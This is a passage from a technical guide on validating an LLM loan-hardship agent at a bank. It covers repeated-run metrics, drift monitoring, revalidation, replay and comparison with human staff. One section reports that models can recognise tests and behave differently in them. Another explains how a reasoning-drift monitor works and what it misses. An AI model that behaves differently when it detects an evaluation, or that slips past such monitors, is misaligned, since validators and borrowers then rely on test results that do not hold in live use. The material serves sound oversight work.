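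Without such a definition, standard measures of similarity can be misleading. Rabanser and colleagues use two measures to compare trajectories. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. The Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other, and they divide this count by the length of the longer sequence. They subtract each result from 1, so identical runs score 1. The table applies both measures to the hardship agent, with its usual route as the reference: loan, payslips, policy, schedule, email.

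| Run compared with the usual route | Similarity of action mix | Similarity of order | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the policy before the payslips | 1.00 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Never reads the policy | 0.89 | 0.80 | No |

When runs are compared by the order of their steps, the dangerous run looks closer to normal than the harmless one. The dangerous run's missing step counts as one deletion, while the harmless run's two swapped steps count as two substitutions. These scores are useful for finding unusual runs among thousands, but not for deciding which of those runs matter.

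The objection fails where each result would be acceptable by itself but people in the same position get different ones. Suppose the policy allowed an employee to grant either one month or two. Either decision would comply, but two borrowers with identical circumstances could get different treatment because of how a server grouped its requests, and the bank would struggle to justify that to the one who got less. A validator should treat this variation as harmful unless the bank has deliberately decided to accept it.

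### Measuring repeated success with pass^k

Once the validator can tell whether a run succeeded, the simplest summary is the average success rate, but this does not show whether the agent would succeed again on the same task. A measure called pass^k does, and Rabanser and colleagues credit it to the 2024 paper that introduced τ-bench. Agents in τ-bench serve simulated customers over several messages and can issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations, so their work is fairly similar to the hardship agent's.

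pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task. If it succeeds with probability *p* each time and the attempts are independent, pass^k for that task is *p*^*k*. The validator averages this over all the tasks. A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. It suits a programmer who can try several versions of some code and keep the one that works. A bank can't send a borrower eight replies and keep the best.

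Nobody knows *p*, so the validator estimates pass^k from *n* runs of which *c* succeeded:

estimated pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*, so the formula gives the share of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. The formula needs at least *k* runs. With nine successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^8 is C(9, 8) / C(10, 8) = 9/45, or 20%.

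That is lower than 0.9⁸, which is 43%. But an agent that truly succeeds 90% of the time will score ten out of ten in 35% of such tests, and the formula then gives 100%. Its average over all possible results is exactly 43%. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power would give an average of 55%, which is too high. Because the formula's estimate for any one task varies widely, the validator should report it only as an average over many tasks.

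The table compares three hypothetical agents that all succeed 90% of the time on average. Its last column gives Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency, the average of (2*p* − 1)² over the tasks. An agent gets 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

| How the agent reaches an average of 90% | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
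| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 43% | 0.64 |
| Succeeds always on half the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest | 58% | 0.68 |
| Succeeds always on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth | 90% | 1.00 |

In the second row, pass^8 is 58%, the average of 100% and 17% (0.8⁸). The gap between 43% and 58% comes from where the mistakes fall, not from overall quality. Each of these agents has the same 43% chance of getting eight different requests all right if the requests arrive at random. The bank should respond to the mistakes differently depending on where they fall.

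An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task can fail on any request, so the bank has no category of requests it can safely hand over. If the weakness is confined to half the tasks, the validator can look for what those tasks have in common, such as borrowers with two jobs. The bank could then send requests of that kind to staff and let the agent act on the rest. Identifying the weak tasks takes a fair number of runs, because an agent with an 80% success rate on a task will still succeed in ten out of ten runs about 11% of the time.

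The agent in the last row has by far the best pass^8 and perfect outcome consistency, but it gives the wrong answer to the same kind of borrower every time. Suppose the bank has each agent decide every request three times before acting, and sends the request to staff whenever the decisions differ. If each request has only one possible wrong answer, the agent that is right 90% of the time on every task would refer 27% of requests and act wrongly on about 1 in 1,000. The agent with the fixed fault would refer none and act wrongly on 100 in 1,000. Repeated runs can expose random mistakes, but the validator has to know the right answer to find a fixed one.

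### Running the test

The validator starts by choosing tasks. For the hardship agent, the validator might draw 40 at random from recent requests and choose another 20 where a mistake is most likely or would do most harm, such as a fall in income of 29% or 31%, a large balance, or a missing payslip. The two groups need separate results, because a combined average would describe neither the normal workload nor the difficult part of it.

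The validator has to hold fixed every part of the agent listed in the inventory entry, because a change to any of them could be mistaken for instability. Comparing successive model versions is a separate exercise for after launch. The agent should work on a copy of the loan database, and the validator should restore both the copy and the agent's memory to the same state before each run. Otherwise, the agent will start the second run with notes on a borrower who is supposed to be new to it. The agent should also have its real permissions over the test records, because with read-only access it could not make the mistakes that matter most.

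The validator should then run each task perhaps ten times. The runs should be spread over different hours and days, as the FSB suggests in an example about document summaries, since the load on the supplier's servers varies. The temperature should be the one the bank will use in practice. It is also worth testing at zero to see how much variation remains without deliberate sampling, although customers will not use the agent at that setting.

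Running each of 40 tasks ten times produces 400 runs, but less information than 400 separate tasks would. If an agent always succeeds on 36 of the tasks and always fails the other four, its success rate is 90%. Treating all 400 runs as independent gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But every run of a task has the same result, so there are only 40 independent observations and the true margin is about 9 points. Testing more tasks would reduce that margin, but repeating the same ones more often would not.

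After repeating the requests unchanged, the validator alters them in ways that should not matter. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of each instruction. They also changed the format of the data the agent received, for instance by renaming fields or writing dates differently. A bank can add irrelevant details, such as the borrower's taste in music, and attach the payslips in reverse order.

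Rabanser and colleagues score the effect of rewording as accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. This ratio can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose the agent gets 90 of 100 requests right in their original wording and 90 right after rewording, but eight have gone from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. The ratio is 1, even though rewording changed the answer for 16 borrowers.

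To interpret those 16 changes, the validator needs to know how often results change under plain repetition. An agent with a 90% success rate on every task would succeed in one run and fail in the other on about 18 requests in 100, even with identical wording (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so the rewording would have added no instability. If the agent had always given the same result with identical wording, the rewording would account for all 16 changes. The validator should therefore compare results request by request and subtract the disagreement that plain repetition produces.

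Rabanser and colleagues injected failures in tools, connections and logins with a probability of 20%. At that rate per call, about two thirds of the hardship agent's runs, with five tool calls each, would meet at least one fault (1 − 0.8⁵). Suppose the loan system saves a new schedule but the confirmation gets lost. An agent that tries again may postpone another two payments, leaving the borrower with four postponed payments, twice what the agent may grant. The agent should look up the loan before retrying. The validator can see whether it did so only by reading the trajectory, so checking that the agent finished the task isn't enough.

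Stress tests go further and use extreme inputs to find the point where performance breaks down. For the hardship agent these might be an income of zero, a payslip in a foreign currency, a 200-page attachment, or several hundred requests within an hour after a large employer closes. Failure in such conditions can be acceptable if the agent stops and refers the case. Failing by making up a figure is much worse. (Attempts to push the agent into forbidden actions are a different test with different statistics.)

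MLCommons, which also contributed to the Agent Reliability Profile, puts these tests in a different order. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) first tests whether an agent is capable of a task, then whether it stays within its bounds, then whether it copes with unusual circumstances. Tests of whether it is predictable and ignores what is irrelevant come only at the top level, after security. The consortium wants to avoid spending effort on advanced tests of products that fail basic ones, which makes sense for a body that might have to cover thousands of tasks. A bank testing one agent should repeat its tests at every level instead of waiting for the top one, because a single pass could be luck if the agent behaves differently from run to run.

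The FSB prefers that institutions set thresholds before they see the results, but acknowledges that this is harder for agents. It suggests separate levels for acceptable performance, results that need investigation and significant problems. Thresholds for the hardship agent might look like this.

| Test | Acceptable | Investigate | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass^8 on ordinary requests | 90% or more | 80% to 90% | Below 80% |
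| Decisions changed by rewording, beyond plain repetition | Up to 1 in 100 | 1 to 3 in 100 | More than 3 in 100 |
| Decision unchanged after a decisive fact changes | None | One | Two or more |
| Schedule changed without reading the policy | None | – | Any |
| Schedule entered twice after a fault | None | – | Any |

The last two rows are floors like those Hsu and colleagues propose, so a good average cannot make up for failing either one. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare but severe failure. The other thresholds should depend on how much harm the bank can tolerate. A pass^8 of 90% corresponds to a success rate of 98.7% per run if the agent is equally reliable on every task. With 1,000 requests a month, that means about 13 wrong outcomes. Before the validator accepts this threshold, the lending department should explain how it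 would find and correct them.

Scoring all these runs takes time. Software can check amounts, dates and whether the agent took a given step. To assess the content of an email, the bank may want to use another language model as a judge, which then also needs validation.

### What studies of repeated runs have found

Rabanser and colleagues have done the broadest study so far. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and handling files. Each model attempted each task five times, at a temperature of zero where the supplier allowed it.

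Overall reliability improved only slightly over those 24 months, while accuracy rose considerably. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low across all the models, so an agent that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. For a bank, this is the less worrying kind of variation, as long as the required checks still come before the action. Costs and computing time also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

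In the altered runs, most models coped well with injected faults and changed data formats, but many had trouble with paraphrased requests, some much more than others. A lending department that has tested its agent thoroughly against system failures may therefore have missed the greater weakness, which matters because borrowers constantly reword requests. In τ-bench, the most common breach of the rules was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules less often, and severe breaches were rare.

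Variation would be easier to manage if agents could predict when they were likely to fail and refer those cases to staff. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence they succeed about 80% of the time. But a model that succeeds on 80% of tasks would be well calibrated if it reported 80% for every task, and those ratings would be useless for choosing which cases to refer. Models have generally become better at rating their successes above their failures on τ-bench, but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the most recent models got worse. A bank whose agent refers cases based on its own confidence should therefore test, on the bank's own requests, whether the agent gives higher ratings to its successes than to its failures.

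Five runs per task are too few to estimate pass^8, and they make outcome consistency look better than it is. A task with a 50% chance of success should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average. The study also used only one set of surrounding software for each benchmark, and different software could change the results. Suppliers have since released newer models, so a bank can use the study's method but not its scores.

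Khatchadourian and Franco, of IBM, applied a much stricter standard to financial tasks, counting two outputs as consistent only if the text was identical. They gave five models three tasks: answering questions about the annual reports of three large US banks, writing structured messages to clients, and turning questions into database queries. They ran each combination of model, task and temperature (0 or 0.2) 16 times, for 480 runs. At a temperature of zero, two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were consistent in every run. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, was consistent in only 12.5% of runs, or two in 16. The other two models reached 75% and 56% on the questions about annual reports. At a temperature of 0.2, database queries stayed stable, while consistency on the annual report questions fell to between 25% and 75%.

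The paper goes well beyond its evidence when it concludes that the small models suit all regulated tasks and labels the largest one non-compliant. Identical text is a poor test of equivalent behaviour, since a model fails if a comma changes but passes if it repeats the same wrong figure. Khatchadourian and Franco define a more useful measure, which counts a difference only if the sources cited change or a number moves by more than 5%, but the headline results are based on exact wording. Even 16 identical outputs out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as 81%. And because the study includes only one model of 120 billion parameters, it can't separate the effect of size from that of design or training. One of the two small models is also IBM's own.

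Still, Rabanser and colleagues found something similar with a different method. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a problem. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the rest. A bank that needs repeatable steps might reasonably include a small model in its comparison if it also measures accuracy.

Errors in the test can also distort the results. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but researchers later found mistakes in 24, including wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy and made the agents look better calibrated, because some confident, correct answers had been marked wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks do not explain the instability. A bank's own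 answer key could easily contain similar mistakes. Before the first run, two experienced employees should work through every request separately. Where they disagree, the bank has to decide whether both answers are acceptable or its policy is unclear.

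## Checking behaviour after deployment: model updates, drift and revalidation

A pre-launch test shows only how the hardship agent behaved on the days it was tested. After launch, the agent handles requests for months while its supplier, tools and borrowers change. Drift is a change over time in an agent's behaviour or the conditions it works under. The second line needs to detect drift, measure it and decide whether the agent may keep its authority.

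### How an approved agent changes

Suppliers often change the models they host without telling customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 endpoints (the addresses at which suppliers serve their models) every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single word or part of a word and recorded the probability the model gave it. The paper reports 37 suspected changes, at seven of the ten suppliers. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. One supplier, Nebius AI, replied that it makes changes regularly but could not share details. A shift in probabilities need not alter any decision, so a suspected change is a reason to retest the model rather than evidence that it has failed.

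A dated model name offers limited protection. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a supplier can routinely alter the configuration behind a dated name and still regard it as the same model. Suppliers also add their own instructions. Changes to these instructions caused three incidents with the chatbot Grok in 2025, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026).

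Changes to tools and data can also alter the agent's decisions. If an update makes the payslip reader return pay after tax instead of before, a borrower who has lost no hours could appear to have lost 30% of her income and qualify for a postponement, even though the payslip reader and the language model are both working normally. Aldridge and Krawciw describe the same problem in trading, where a vendor's upgrade can shift a strategy's returns without setting off any alert, because no single component is broken.

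The agent's memory changes with every case. If it misread a payslip and noted that the borrower's income was "unverified", it would start from that note when the borrower wrote again and ask for extra documents. A test that begins with an empty memory would miss this.

Finally, the borrowers may change. Suppose the agent succeeds on 99% of requests about reduced hours and 90% of requests about lost jobs. If requests about lost jobs rise from 10% to 50% of the total, the agent's overall success rate falls from 98.1% to 94.5%, even though the agent has not changed since the validator approved it.

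### Calendar reviews and revalidation triggers

A yearly review is too slow for changes like these. Han tested four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus that came out over 185 days, or about one every two months. At that pace, a bank that adopted every release would change versions about six times between reviews. Han therefore argues that a bank should renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the surrounding software or the retained evidence materially changes.

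That works for abrupt changes the bank knows about. But memory fills up gradually, and borrowers' circumstances can shift a little each month without any event to prompt a review. A calendar review can catch gradual drift and check that the triggers still work. The bank should use both triggers and calendar reviews, with the calendar setting the longest permitted gap between tests. For the hardship agent, the triggers might be these.

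| Event | How the bank finds out | What the validator retests |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier announces a new model version | Contractual notice, release notes | Old and new versions on the same tasks, then shadow running |
| The hosted model changes without notice | Automatic probes | The fixed set of tasks, the same day |
| The bank moves to another host for the same model | Procurement records | As for a new version |
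| Someone edits the instructions or the software | The live text no longer matches the approved text | The fixed set; everything if the order or number of agents changes |
| A tool or the hardship policy changes | The owning team's change log | Every task that depends on it, with corrected answers |
| Someone widens the agent's permissions | Comparison with the inventory entry | The risk tier and the controls |
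| The mix of requests moves outside the tested range | Monthly counts by type | New tasks drawn from the new mix |
| An alert, complaint or incident reveals an error | Live sampling, complaints records | The cause, and similar cases |
| Twelve months pass without a full review | Calendar | Everything, including the triggers |

A change of host belongs in the table because *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports large differences in stability between suppliers of nominally the same model. Rearranging the agents can matter as much. Han replaced a single agent with a chain of ten, keeping the model and the 32 cases the same. Each arrangement gave the same decisions every time it ran, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases.

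Unannounced changes are the hardest to notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection* describes a method that looks for short requests on which the model's leading candidates for the next word are almost tied. Even a slight change to the model alters its answers to these requests, so the bank can send them regularly and watch for a shift. The method needs no access to the model's probabilities and costs about a thirtieth as much as alternatives. It detects a change in the model, but the bank still has to test whether the agent's decisions have changed.

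### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

To compare the old and new versions of an agent, the validator needs a regression set, a fixed collection of tasks with agreed answers that both versions attempt. The set can start with the pre-launch tasks, and the validator can add one whenever the agent makes a new kind of mistake. As in the pre-launch tests, every run of a task starts from the same frozen state, but for some tasks that state now includes several months of notes in the agent's memory. The validator should also keep some tasks secret from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the instructions until those particular tasks pass. If the bank wants to change the model and the instructions together, it should first test each change separately, as *AI Assurance* (2026) advises, or it will not know which one caused a problem.

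Suppose the approved version succeeds on 95% of the set, including its difficult cases, and the validator wants to detect a fall to 90%. If each version attempts different tasks, the number of tasks per version is

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall at 80%. For success rates of 0.95 and 0.90, the formula gives about 435 tasks per version. With only 60 tasks per version, the test would detect the fall less than one time in five.

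Giving both versions the same tasks can reduce the number, because a hard task is then hard for both. McNemar's test, the usual method for paired results of this kind, ignores tasks that both versions pass or both fail. It compares regressions, which only the old version passes, with gains, which only the new version passes. If *b* is the share of regressions and *c* the share of gains, the number of tasks is approximately

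*n* = [1.96√(*b* + *c*) + 0.84√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)]² / (*b* − *c*)²

The saving depends on how far the two versions fail on the same tasks. In every row below, success falls from 95% to 90%.

| Overlap between the versions' failures | Regressions | Gains | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 9.5% | 4.5% | 437 |
| Partial | 7% | 2% | 281 |
| Large | 6% | 1% | 218 |
| The new version fails wherever the old one did, and on more | 5% | 0% | 155 |

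Pairing can halve the required sample size if failures cluster on the same hard tasks, but it doesn't reduce it if failures fall at random. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked a paired sample-size calculation on three pairs of language models. At the calculated sample sizes, McNemar's test detected the difference in 79.6% to 82.7% of trials, against a target of 80%.

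If 13 of 218 tasks regressed and two improved, that would be strong evidence of a decline, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If 13 regressed and seven improved, chance would produce such a split 26% of the time, and the test would find no significant change. But 13 kinds of borrower might get a worse result than before. *The Regression Tax* (2026), which tests whether libraries of added skills help agents, reports regressions and gains separately for this reason. It ran each task only once per condition, so some of the individual changes it reports may be luck.

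Repeated runs are more useful here than in estimating a single agent's success rate, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from Miller's 2024 work at Anthropic in which collecting more responses per question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore proposes three verdicts. A new version fails if the decline is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. It passes if the decline is not significant and the test had enough power to find one. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the bank should run more tasks before it switches. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) shows why the inconclusive verdict is needed. It compared agents built on Claude Opus 4.7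 and 4.8 under matched conditions. The newer model generally scored higher, but the older one scored higher in one group of results that contained only a single pair.

Scoring can also bias the comparison. If a language model judges the agent's emails, it may make different errors on the old and new versions, even if the judge itself hasn't changed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) sets out to test whether this happens. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the old version's failures but 40% of the new version's, because the new one writes more persuasively. A fall in the true pass rate from 95% to 90% would then look like a fall from 95.5% to 94%. Staff should therefore score a sample from both versions themselves.

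### Shadow running, live samples and rollback

A regression set contains only situations that somebody thought to include. Shadow running exposes the new version to situations missing from the set by running it on live cases without letting its decisions take effect. The bank sends each hardship request to both versions. The approved version acts as usual, while the new one enters its schedule in a test copy of the loan system and its email is not sent. The FSB describes a similar comparison between a deployed "champion" model and a "challenger".

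Shadow running needs little scoring because staff only have to judge the cases where the two versions act differently. If the versions take equivalent actions, they are both right or both wrong, and the case does not count towards McNemar's test. At 1,000 requests a month, the bank would collect 218 pairs in about a week. If the versions acted differently on 7% of them, staff would have about 15 cases to judge. The method is weaker for requests that need several messages, because the borrower never sees the new version's questions and so cannot answer if it asks for another payslip.

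*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes a compatibility gate, which blocks a supplier's update until it has passed the customer's own tests. The bank can use a gate only if it controls when it switches versions. If the supplier replaces the model without changing the address the bank connects to, the new model starts handling requests before the bank can test it.

The bank therefore also needs to check live decisions. Suppose the agent succeeded on 98.7% of ordinary requests at launch, and employees independently review 100 randomly chosen cases a month. If performance hadn't changed, an alert set at four or more errors a month would go off by chance about once in two years. If success fell to 95%, the alert would have a 74% chance of going off in the first month and a 93% chance within two months. By then, about 100 borrowers would have received a wrong outcome, so a sample this small is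 too slow for catching severe errors. Software should check every case for severe errors, such as a third postponed payment.

The bank should also track how many requests the agent grants, refuses and refers. A monitor that measured only consistency would have given a perfect score to the system in Han's study that could no longer tell credit applicants apart. That system approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom an earlier credit model had denied.

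The response to an alert should depend on its severity. The FSB suggests monitoring the system more closely if concerns are mild, and updating, redeveloping or retiring it if results are poor. In the meantime, the bank could also limit the agent to lower-risk work. For example, the hardship agent might recommend decisions to staff instead of carrying them out itself.

Rollback, or returning to the earlier version, is quicker but may be impossible if the supplier has withdrawn that version. It also doesn't undo what the faulty version did. Borrowers still have the schedules it entered, and the agent's memory still contains the notes it made. The bank has to restore the memory from before the change and find every affected loan. It also needs enough staff to take over while the agent is suspended. The OCC (2026) framework directs examiners' attention to whether a bank can contain and recover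 from an agent's failure while critical processes continue.

### Monitoring the agent's reasoning

To catch changes in an agent's reasoning that its decisions do not reveal, Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring the reasoning text. An embedding model, which is software that turns text into a list of numbers, gives passages with similar meanings similar lists. For a high-risk agent, the average list from at least 500 validated runs becomes a baseline called the Golden Path. Validators read at least 10% of those runs to confirm that the reasoning is acceptable. The monitor then compares the baseline *g* with the average *p* of the 100 most recent live runs:

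*D* = 1 − (*g* · *p*) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two averages, so *D* is zero when they point in the same direction. To find out how large *D* can be by chance, Narayanan and Nagaraj draw random samples of 500 and 100 from the validated runs and calculate *D* between them. They do this 1,000 times and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of the results exceed. The sample sizes have to match those in live use. When Narayanan and Nagaraj instead split the 500 runs into two halves, the comparison had less noise than the live one, so the threshold was too low and flagged about 90% of high-risk agents that had not drifted.

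If *D* exceeds the threshold, a validator reads a sample of the agent's recent reasoning. If *D* exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, or if a high-risk agent's review is still unresolved after two days, the agent stops work until it passes full validation again.

Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the arithmetic of this method but not its use on real reasoning. Their 17 simulated agents produced random lists of 128 numbers, with no language model involved. The monitor flagged all seven agents with added drift and none of the other ten. But the added drift was large, putting *D* at 3.3 to 8.3 times the threshold.

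The method could easily miss a subtler change because it compares averages. The threshold for high-risk agents in the simulation was about 0.02. Ignoring noise, roughly one run in six would have to switch to completely unrelated reasoning before *D* reached that value. If the agent reasoned badly only about borrowers with two jobs, the monitor would probably miss the problem. With daily checks, the monitor would also raise about 18 false alarms a year.

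Narayanan and Nagaraj also propose suspending an agent whenever its model version changes and checking its instructions against the approved copy each time it is used, but they did not test either rule. Checking the instructions takes few resources, and any bank could start with it. Automatic suspension is safe only if staff can handle the requests that keep arriving.

Aldridge and Krawciw propose a monitor that estimates how much an agent loses by acting on predicted costs instead of the costs that actually occur. They too illustrate it only with synthetic data. The monitor also needs a measurable cost for every decision, which a trading or fraud agent can usually supply but the hardship agent can't.

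### Replaying past decisions

A borrower may complain in September about a refusal in April. The bank then has to account for a decision made by a version of the agent that it may no longer be able to run.

Han measured how often later Claude Opus releases reproduced earlier decisions. Four releases each decided 32 invented cases three times, with eight cases each in credit, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio rebalancing. The second release gave the same usual decision as the first on all 32 cases, while the third and fourth each matched the first on 29. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as holding a share instead of buying it. The third and fourth releases differed in which cases changed, so decisions were still shifting even though the overall agreement rate was stable. Because the sample was small, the true rate of change could be anywhere from about 2% to 25%.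 The study compared announced releases, so it is not evidence of silent changes.

Han also found that suppliers can remove the settings that a replay needs. Claude Opus 5, for example, rejects requests that set the temperature to zero. Even under the tightest settings available, a dated release of Claude Haiku departed from its usual decision once in 320 runs. Claude Opus 5 did so once in 960 runs, when it referred a credit application that it normally approved. Han treats these two departures as proof that exact replay is not guaranteed, but does not use them to estimate how often it fails.

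To show that the problem does not depend on language models, Han repeated the exercise with an ordinary credit model. The first version learned from 5,808 loan records and the second from 7,745, with the same code and thresholds. On 1,937 other applicants, the two versions ranked risk almost equally well but reached different decisions in 23 cases. The old version gave one applicant a risk of 0.5580 and denied the loan. The new version gave the same applicant 0.5488, just under the denial threshold of 0.55, and referred the case to staff. Each version gave the same answer every time it was rerun, so only the old one could reproduce the denial. Because Han had kept it, he could also change the applicant's details one at a time and confirm that the stated reasons had affected the decision.

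Han concludes that banks should keep an evidence bundle for an agent's decisions. It would contain the model if the bank runs it, the exact tool results, the temperature and random seed, the messages between agents, and the policy thresholds in force. The successful replay involved only the credit model, a short formula that fits in a small file, so the bundle remains a proposal for language-model agents.

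If a supplier hosts the model, the bank can preserve everything except the model. Suppose that in September the bank reviews a request its agent refused in April. It can run the model's stored responses through the April version of its software to see which tool results the agent received and whether its limits held. An employee can check whether the refusal followed the policy on the recorded facts. Sending the same request to the September model shows only what the agent would do now. Using the dated release from April, if the supplier still offers it, comes closer to reproducing the original decision, but the supplier may have changed the system that runs it.

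The bank can negotiate advance notice of model changes and a period in which the old and new versions are both available. The FSB reports that some large banks already include change notification in their contracts. According to Han, if the bank must be able to reproduce the original decision, it has to either run the model on its own machines or give the agent less authority.

### Tests that a model can recognise

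Tests also differ from live work in ways that a language model can detect. Test borrowers often have invented names and tidy documents, and the same request may arrive ten times. Researchers have found that recent models can often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, and that some behave differently when they do. A model may do this without any intention to deceive, if training on many test-like tasks has taught it to respond to them in a particular way.

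Suppose the hardship agent never exceeds its limits in 1,000 test runs. If live requests resembled the tests, the bank could be 95% confident that the true breach rate was below 0.3%. If the model can recognise tests, that figure applies only to requests that look like tests. Ten times as many breach-free runs would lower the figure to 0.03%, but it would be no more relevant to live requests. A pre-deployment test can therefore prove that an agent is unfit, but a pass justifies only limited authority at first, which the bank can extend as evidence from live work accumulates.

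The validator can make tests more like live use by building them from real requests, with their spelling mistakes and badly scanned payslips. Shadow running helps because the requests are live, although a test copy of the loan system may still contain clues that the agent is being tested. The validator can search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none proves little. Comparing similar test and live cases is more informative. If the agent reads the policy before acting in 99% of test runs but only 93% of comparable live ones, the validator should rely on the live figure and find out what differs.

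## Comparing an agent with human performance

Repeated runs and monitoring can show that the hardship agent behaves consistently and has not changed since its approval, but not whether its error rate is acceptable. To judge that, the validator can use a human baseline, which is a measurement of how well people do the same work. This is a more realistic standard than a perfect answer key. An agent that gets 5% of requests wrong looks poor against the answer key, but the employees who would otherwise handle those requests make mistakes too.

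### Choosing the comparator

The validator should compare the agent with the staff who would do the work without it. If ordinary staff would handle the hardship requests, the standard should be the average employee, because the comparison then shows whether borrowers as a group would be better or worse off with the agent. The best staff are a fairer standard for work the bank already reserves for them, such as requests from borrowers close to bankruptcy.

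A bank can easily mistake lucky employees for its best ones. Suppose 20 employees all have a true error rate of 6%, and the bank reviews 50 cases from each. There is a 60% chance that at least one of them will have made no errors, and the bank would then hold the agent to a standard that nobody on its staff can sustain. To avoid this, the bank should choose the employees on one set of cases and measure their error rate on another.

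Employees also use software. If they normally have a calculator that works out the fall in income from two payslips, testing them without it will overstate how well the agent performs relative to them.

If the agent only recommends decisions, the validator should compare employees who see its advice with similar employees who don't. The agent's own error rate doesn't predict the result well, because the result also depends on how well people supervise agents.

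The human standard used for comparison can decide whether an agent passes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. It reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so an organisation that normally hires contractors for that job could have passed those two models.

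### A workflow without an agent

*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) argues for also comparing the agent with a deterministic workflow that contains no language model. The paper concerns agents that help bank staff validate models, but its argument applies equally to the hardship agent. An agent project often brings digital records, agreed document versions and automatic checks, which save time and prevent errors even without the agent. If the bank compares the old manual process with the new process as a whole, it credits the agent with all of these gains.

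Ahmadi Achachlouei would make two comparisons instead. The bank first compares the workflow with manual practice, and then compares the same workflow with and without one agent task. The agent also has to save enough staff time to pay for itself. The break-even saving per case, in hours, is

*h*\* = (*C*/*N* + *c*) / *r*

Here *C* is the agent's fixed cost, *N* the number of cases, *c* the other non-labour costs per case and *r* the cost of an hour of staff time. Suppose the hardship agent costs $60,000 a year plus $0.50 per request, the bank receives 12,000 requests a year, and an hour of staff time costs $60. The agent then has to save more than 5.5 minutes of staff time per request.

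Suppose staff need 20 minutes per request by hand, 8 minutes with a program that reads the figures from a web form and applies the 30% rule, and 6 minutes with both the program and the agent, including time spent checking the agent's work. The program saves 12 minutes and the agent only two more, so the bank should install the program and do without the agent. Comparing the full process only with manual practice would show a saving of 14 minutes and make the agent seem well worth its cost. To allow for chance, Ahmadi Achachlouei approves an agent only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the time it saves is above the break-even figure.

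To check the scoring method, Ahmadi Achachlouei planted five faults in variants of an invented credit model and ran five scripts in place of agents. The workflow's fixed tests already reported three of the faults, so a script that only repeated their results found those three. Three other flawed scripts got the same score: one escalated everything, one reported harmless differences as defects, and one accepted whatever the developers had written. Only the model script found the two faults that the workflow had missed.

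Ahmadi Achachlouei then added a check for one of those two faults to the workflow. The script that repeated the workflow's reports now found four faults out of five, although the script itself had not changed. The scripts show that the scoring rules can tell these behaviours apart, but not whether a real agent would find anything new. Ahmadi Achachlouei has proposed testing this in a pilot with 24 outputs from a real agent.

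The agent project deserves some credit if, as a lending department might argue, nobody would have built the workflow without it. But that does not justify letting a language model change payment schedules if fixed rules, which a validator can check by hand, would do the same work. The hardship agent is more likely to be useful for requests that a form cannot capture, such as those involving irregular pay or a letter from an employer, so the bank should measure its contribution there.

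### Designing a fair comparison

Employees and the agent should work on the same cases. Requests that staff have already decided in their ordinary work are a good source, because people tend to take more care when they know they are being tested. The agent must then see only what the employee saw at the time. For example, a note from June that the borrower has found a new job would give the agent an unfair advantage on a decision from April.

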